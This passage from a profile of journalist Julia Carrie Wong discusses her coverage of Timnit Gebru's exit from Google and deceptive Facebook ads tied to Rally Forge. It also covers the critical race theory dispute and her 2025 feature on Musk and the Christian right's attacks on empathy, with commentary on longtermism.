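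"Fired" is a better word than "resigned" for Gebru's departure. Google's claim that she resigned has some basis, since she did say that she would go if it refused. But she had proposed to leave later, and Google chose to end her employment at once, partly because of an email that had nothing to do with her offer. It would have had no need to bring up her conduct if it were simply accepting a resignation.

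Dean also defended the decision about the paper, saying that Google required two weeks for review and had received this one a day before the deadline. He complained that the paper ignored newer research on making models more efficient and less biased. Gebru said she had told the public relations and policy staff about the project before writing it and had asked more than 30 researchers for feedback. Both accounts can be true, because hearing about a paper is different from reviewing the finished draft. But Dean acknowledged in the same email that someone at Google had approved the submission.

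Dean's criticism of the research is difficult to check against the published paper. The paper discusses smaller and more efficient models, but a footnote cites a web page its authors consulted on 21 January 2021, so they were still revising it after Gebru had left. Objections like Dean's would normally lead to revisions, and they don't explain why Google wanted the paper withdrawn. The conference's reviewers accepted it.

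Many of Gebru's supporters thought Google was protecting a profitable technology. One employee told Simonite that resistance to research grew "the closer the research started getting to search and ads". In a later case that supports this view, Nicholas Carlini, another Google researcher, complained that company lawyers had toned down a different paper on language models and removed references to Google's technology. But Simonite could not establish who had made the decision about Gebru's paper, and reported other possible reasons for it, including rivalry with other ethics teams and managers' irritation with Gebru, who often challenged colleagues over racism and sexism.

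### The protest letter and Wong's comment

Gebru's supporters published an open letter on the evening of Thursday 3 December, calling her exit a "retaliatory firing" and "unprecedented research censorship". They wanted Dean and the others involved to explain how they had rejected the paper, and asked Google Research to commit to academic freedom. NPR reported that more than 200 Google employees and a similar number of outsiders had signed by that evening. By midmorning on Friday in California, the letter had more than 1,400 signatures, nearly 600 of them from Google, according to Kahn (2020) in *Backlash against Google grows over firing of prominent Black A.I. researcher*. Later that day, Agence France-Presse counted nearly 2,500 names, including more than 1,000 Google employees, in a report The Vibes published as *Backlash at Google over black researcher’s firing* (2020).

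Computing's undated article *Google employees express anger over 'sacking' of Timnit Gebru* reports that 2,060 employees and 2,658 outside supporters had signed the letter. It eventually had about 2,700 signatures from Google and 4,300 from elsewhere.

Wong covered the protest for the Guardian. This time Platformer, not Wong, had published the main documents, Gebru's email to the list and Dean's reply. A comment on Twitter set Wong apart from other reporters. Columbia Journalism Review's *Google silences and then fires a Black artificial-intelligence expert* (2020) quoted it on 10 December. In it, she compared Gebru with Andy Rubin, a former Google executive accused of sexual misconduct, which he denied. Wong wrote that Google had given Rubin "$90m and a hero's farewell" but had fired Gebru over "a somewhat critical email" about problems the company admitted having.

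The comparison is apt in one respect, because Gebru had joined thousands of Google employees in walking out after The New York Times reported the $90 million payment in 2018. She had started at the company two months before the walkout. Google's own figures also support Wong's point about problems it had admitted. Black employees made up 3.4% of its American staff in 2020, and Black women had become more likely to leave over the previous year.

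But Wong took Gebru's side by treating her exit as a firing. That is reasonable, but she left out the paper and Gebru's conditions for staying. "Somewhat critical" is also too mild for an email in which a manager told colleagues that their diversity work was pointless and that they should seek outside pressure on the company. The tweet is a good criticism of how Google treated the two people, but a reader would need Wong's or other news coverage to understand why Gebru left.

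Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, wrote to staff on 9 December that the company must accept responsibility for a prominent Black woman having "left Google unhappily". Gebru objected that he was sorry for the consequences, not for what Google had done to her. A week later, her former team asked for her return at a higher level and for Kacholia's removal from their chain of command, Eidelson and Bergen (2020) reported in *Google workers escalate fight over ouster of top A.I. researcher*. Google instead fired Mitchell in February 2021, saying that she had taken confidential documents. According to Simonite, she had been searching her own work email for notes on alleged discrimination.

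Bender and colleagues presented the paper that March. Two months later Google announced that large language models would have a bigger role in its search engine and voice assistant. Gebru founded the independent Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute in December 2021. In 2024 it worked with two German institutions on a report about the exploitation of data workers, including people who label the material AI systems learn from.

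## Features after the technology beat

After April 2021, Wong wrote more about the American right and less about the inner workings of technology companies. Technology still appeared in her work. One of her first articles after the change was about Facebook ads, and Elon Musk is a central figure in her long April 2025 feature on opposition to empathy.

### Fake Green Party ads and critical race theory

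The ads story of 7 July 2021 followed from Sophie Zhang's disclosures. In June the Guardian had reported that Rally Forge, a right-wing marketing firm, ran a $5,000 Facebook ad campaign just before the 2018 midterms under the name America Progress Now. The ads praised democratic socialism and promoted Green Party candidates in close races, in the hope of taking votes from Democrats. According to Common Dreams (2021), Facebook investigated after the election and quickly found that the people behind the page were also administrators for Turning Point USA, a pro-Trump student organization. Facebook decided that neither group had broken its rules.

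Zhang, who had taken part in that investigation, wondered whether Rally Forge would have "escalated to troll farms" if Facebook had deterred it in 2018. In 2020, according to Techdirt, the firm recruited teenagers to post pro-Trump comments under false identities, and Facebook banned it permanently.

A $5,000 campaign probably didn't decide any election, but the government handled it poorly. The Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, complained to the Federal Election Commission (FEC) in 2019. Evan Muhlstein then told the commission that he alone had failed to report the spending, and blamed his inexperience. The FEC dismissed the case without investigating, and one commissioner called the complaint "wild speculation". Zhang pointed out that the FEC had never asked Facebook who ran the page, though she thought the company might well have refused to help.

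The Guardian published Facebook documents that contradicted Muhlstein. Campaign Legal Center's *Request for DOJ Investigation into Evan Muhlstein and America Progress Now* (2021) asked the Justice Department to examine whether he had made false statements to the FEC. Wong reported the request the same day. In the Guardian's *US urged to investigate deceptive Facebook ads tied to rightwing group*, the center's Brendan Fischer said Muhlstein had given the impression that he created, placed and financed the ads by himself. The documents had given the center evidence it lacked in 2019, a more direct result than most of Wong's Facebook reporting produced.

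Wong's coverage of the dispute over critical race theory took her further from the technology companies. She discussed the dispute on the Harvard Business Review podcast in July 2021. *Understanding the attacks on critical race theory* (López, Molnar and colleagues, 2021) attributes the theory to legal scholars of the 1970s who studied how race and racism had shaped American institutions. By September 2021, Republican legislators in 26 states had introduced bills to ban certain teaching about race, and eight states had adopted bans.

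Christopher Rufo, a fellow at the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, wrote on Twitter that he and his allies would make the name "critical race theory" toxic as they "put all of the various cultural insanities under that brand category". López and colleagues, who oppose the campaign, thought it would be hard to find a school that taught the theory. A leading campaigner wrote in City Journal that public schools had made eight-year-olds deconstruct their racial identities and told white teachers to undergo "antiracist therapy". Parents could reasonably object to such lessons even if they weren't critical race theory, a distinction that Rufo's tweet suggests mattered little to him.

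### The case against empathy

Four years later, Wong's feature *Loathe thy neighbor: Elon Musk and the Christian right are waging war on empathy* (8 April 2025) covered another effort to discredit a word. CleanTechnica (2025) recommended the article and quoted its summary line, which describes an "unholy alliance" that presents empathy as "a parasitic plague". Wong had interviewed Musk in 2017 about worker injuries at Tesla, his car company, according to the notes for her later interview on Tech Won't Save Us.

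According to Berlatsky (2025), in *What We Can Learn from the Right's Attack On "Toxic Empathy"*, the alliance Wong describes consists of Christian nationalists, technology billionaires and enthusiasts for evolutionary psychology, who object to empathy for different reasons. The secular version of the objection is "suicidal empathy", a phrase from Gad Saad, a Canadian marketing professor. Saad argues that a society can become so anxious to be kind, especially to outsiders such as illegal immigrants, that it makes decisions that endanger its survival. As Wong showed, Musk took the idea from Saad and repeated it on Joe Rogan's podcast in early 2025, when Musk was in charge of cutting federal spending for President Trump. He called empathy "the fundamental weakness of Western civilization".

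The religious version is "toxic empathy", the title of a 2024 book by the conservative podcaster Allie Beth Stuckey. She means empathy that leads Christians to approve of what God calls sinful or to support harmful policies. Joe Rigney, a pastor, published *The Sin of Empathy* in February 2025. Doug Wilson, a Christian nationalist pastor and associate of Rigney's, goes further and treats empathy as a kind of idolatry. In a podcast quoted in Baptist News Global's *Here's who's behind the war on empathy*, Wilson complained that victims who ask for empathy are "like God" and "demand everything from you".

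Saad worries about the survival of the West and Stuckey about obedience to scripture, but both think that progressives exploit a decent feeling to get people to accept bad policies, especially on immigration and gay and transgender rights. In January 2025 Mariann Budde, an Episcopal bishop, asked Trump in a sermon to have mercy on immigrants and LGBT people. Saad cited the sermon on Rogan's podcast as an example of suicidal empathy. Stuckey called it toxic empathy, and Rigney attacked it too.

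It is less clear who influenced whom. The Nation introduced its podcast with Wong by saying that Musk's opposition to empathy "comes out of the Christian right". This is hard to reconcile with her finding that he got it from Saad, whose argument is not religious. ChurchLeaders' *The Scandal of Evangelical Empathy* gives a more plausible account, in which Musk, who calls himself a "cultural Christian" but not a believer, both influenced the evangelical debate and took ideas from it.

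Wong's most serious claim, quoted in *MAGA’s ‘war on empathy’ might not be original, but it is dangerous* (Cameron and Jones Square, 2025), is that the movement is building an "ideological architecture to excuse violence and suffering on a mass scale". David French, a New York Times columnist and a Christian, made a milder version of the point. Trump had cut programs that many evangelicals and conservative Catholics had long supported, including money for religious charities that help the poor. French thought that Trump's Christian supporters needed a moral framework for accepting the cuts, and that attacks on empathy gave them one.

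French's version is easier to defend. Stuckey's book came out before Trump returned to office, so she can't have written it to excuse those cuts, though readers could use it that way afterwards. Wong's wording suggests an intention that would be hard to prove for everyone in the alliance.

### Rigney's defense

Rigney doesn't object to all compassion, but in his book he warns against an "excess of compassion", in which sharing someone's emotions "overwhelms our minds and sweeps us off our feet". He argues that a person in that state can't judge whether what the sufferer wants is right, so anyone with a sad enough story can lead them astray. On a podcast with Al Mohler, the head of a Southern Baptist seminary, Rigney said most people can hardly imagine empathy doing harm, so it would be a good place for the devil to hide.

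McCammon interviewed Rigney for NPR in March 2025, in *How empathy came to be seen as a weakness in conservative circles*. Rigney told her that women are naturally more empathetic and therefore better at nurturing. He thinks this also makes them "ill-suited" to guarding a church's doctrine, because that requires a willingness to draw lines. He fears that a leader who feels too much for an oppressed group will "abandon our biblical confession" to help it. He said that he wouldn't object to being called a Christian nationalist, and that a Christian society would also be good for religious minorities.

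The first half of this argument is respectable. Paul Bloom, a Yale psychologist and an atheist, made a similar argument in his 2016 book *Against Empathy*. Feeling what a murder victim's family feels may make us want revenge more than justice, and we may forget many others who need help if we feel for one child. Current Affairs' *The Right’s Latest Culture War Crusade is Against Empathy* points out that Stuckey and Bloom both describe emotion pulling people away from a moral rule, and disagree only about the rule. Even French accepts that "there are times when the head has to overrule the heart".

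Even if women are more empathetic on average, that doesn't justify excluding them from the clergy. An average says little about any one woman, and a church that worried about manipulation could test each candidate for it, men included. Rigney also assumes that the doctrine is right. If a teaching is cruel, listening to the people it hurts is one of the best ways to find out. Current Affairs makes this point in reply to Bloom and Stuckey, arguing that empathy supplies information that any moral judgment needs. Rigney would presumably answer that scripture has already settled the matter, but that won't persuade anyone who reads it differently.

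### What other writers added

Salon's *MAGA's war on empathy exposes misogynist fears* came out the same week as Wong's feature and starts from her account. It argues that the secular and religious critics share a contempt for women, because both regard empathy as feminine. Rigney's remarks fit this argument well. So does a post by William Wolfe, a former aide to Mohler, who called the four women on the Supreme Court the "Four Horsewomen of Suicidal Empathy" after they dissented in a case about sending Venezuelan immigrants to a prison in El Salvador. The post also supports Wong's account, because it shows a religious conservative using Saad's secular phrase.

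The evidence about Saad himself is weaker. He often tells the story of a Norwegian man who felt guilty when Norway deported the Somali immigrant who had raped him. Salon reads it as a fable about empathy turning men into women. Saad mocks the man for calling himself a feminist, but the story is at least as much about immigration. People who use the man as a warning tend to leave out that he also wrote that he felt "relief and joy" at the deportation.

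Cameron and Jones Square, who study literature, looked for older versions of the argument. In the 18th and 19th centuries, writers described sympathy as a contagion that could spread disorder through a crowd, much as Saad now calls open borders a "parasitic idea". Wong had quoted Susan Lanzoni, a historian of psychology, who said she had never seen such vilification of empathy. These accounts can both be right, because the word "empathy" dates only from 1909 and the earlier attacks were on what people then called sympathy.

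Their other, more alarming parallel is with early eugenics. Musk told Rogan that he believed in caring about other people, but that "you need to have empathy for civilization as a whole". Early eugenicists also asked people to direct their sympathy at society instead of at individuals, and used this to justify forced sterilization. The resemblance is real, but it doesn't make Musk a eugenicist, since a health minister who refuses to fund one patient's very expensive drug in order to treat a thousand others reasons the same way. The important differences are in whom people count as part of the whole and what they are willing to do to everyone else.

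Berlatsky's essay usefully corrects the idea of a "war on empathy". He argues that Stuckey uses empathy constantly and only changes who receives it. When she writes about the murder of George Floyd, a Black man, by the white police officer Derek Chauvin, she soon asks how anyone could know what was in Chauvin's heart. On abortion, she moves the reader's attention from the woman to the fetus, and on immigration, from deported families to the victims of crimes by immigrants. Saad's Norwegian story also works only if listeners imagine themselves as the man. If Berlatsky is right, the people Wong wrote about are fighting over who deserves empathy, and calls for more of it won't settle the dispute.

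The movement kept growing after these articles. Saad's book *Suicidal Empathy* debuted at number one on a New York Times nonfiction list in May 2026, so Wong was right to treat the idea as more than a passing remark by Musk.

### Musk and longtermism

Wong discussed the feature with Paris Marx on *Tech Won't Save Us* in May 2025. They also discussed longtermism. Longtermists argue that people who will live thousands of years from now matter as much as people alive today, and that there could be vastly more of them. If we can affect whether those people exist, or how well they live, doing so may matter more than most of what we could do for anyone now.

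The Nation's description of the episode links Musk's position to "previous discussions of longtermism", but doesn't attribute the idea to either speaker. It was probably Marx's, since Marx had already made at least two episodes on the subject with Émile Torres, a prominent critic of longtermism. The notes to one of them, Tech Won't Save Us' *The Dangerous Ideology of the Tech Elite*, describe longtermism as a way for billionaires to justify ignoring present crises while they get richer and pursue space colonies. Torres told Menhard, in *An odd and peculiar ideology*, that longtermism is the central school of thought for Musk.

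Musk and the longtermists both ask people to look past the person suffering in front of them to something much larger. Bloom's case against empathy may connect the two, since Current Affairs calls his outlook "adjacent" to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and that many longtermists come from.

But Bloom and Saad disagree about whose interests count. Bloom argues that empathy is too narrow and favors whoever happens to catch our attention, while Saad argues that it goes too readily to outsiders at the expense of one's own group. Someone who accepted Bloom's argument might well send more money abroad, whereas Musk was cutting humanitarian aid. Longtermists are supposed to care about future people equally, wherever they live. To reach Musk's position, they would have to believe that immigration to Western countries threatens the future of humanity,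 which nothing in longtermism implies.

The connection to longtermism is weaker still for the Christian half of the alliance Wong describes. Stuckey believes Jesus will return and end all suffering and migration, so she has no reason to base her ethics on the welfare of people thousands of years from now. Longtermism may help explain why Musk finds it natural to talk about civilization as a whole, but it doesn't explain why he thinks empathy is destroying it, which Saad's influence explains much better.

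Many longtermists also worry that AI could cause human extinction. Wong does not appear to have commented publicly on that risk or on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend.
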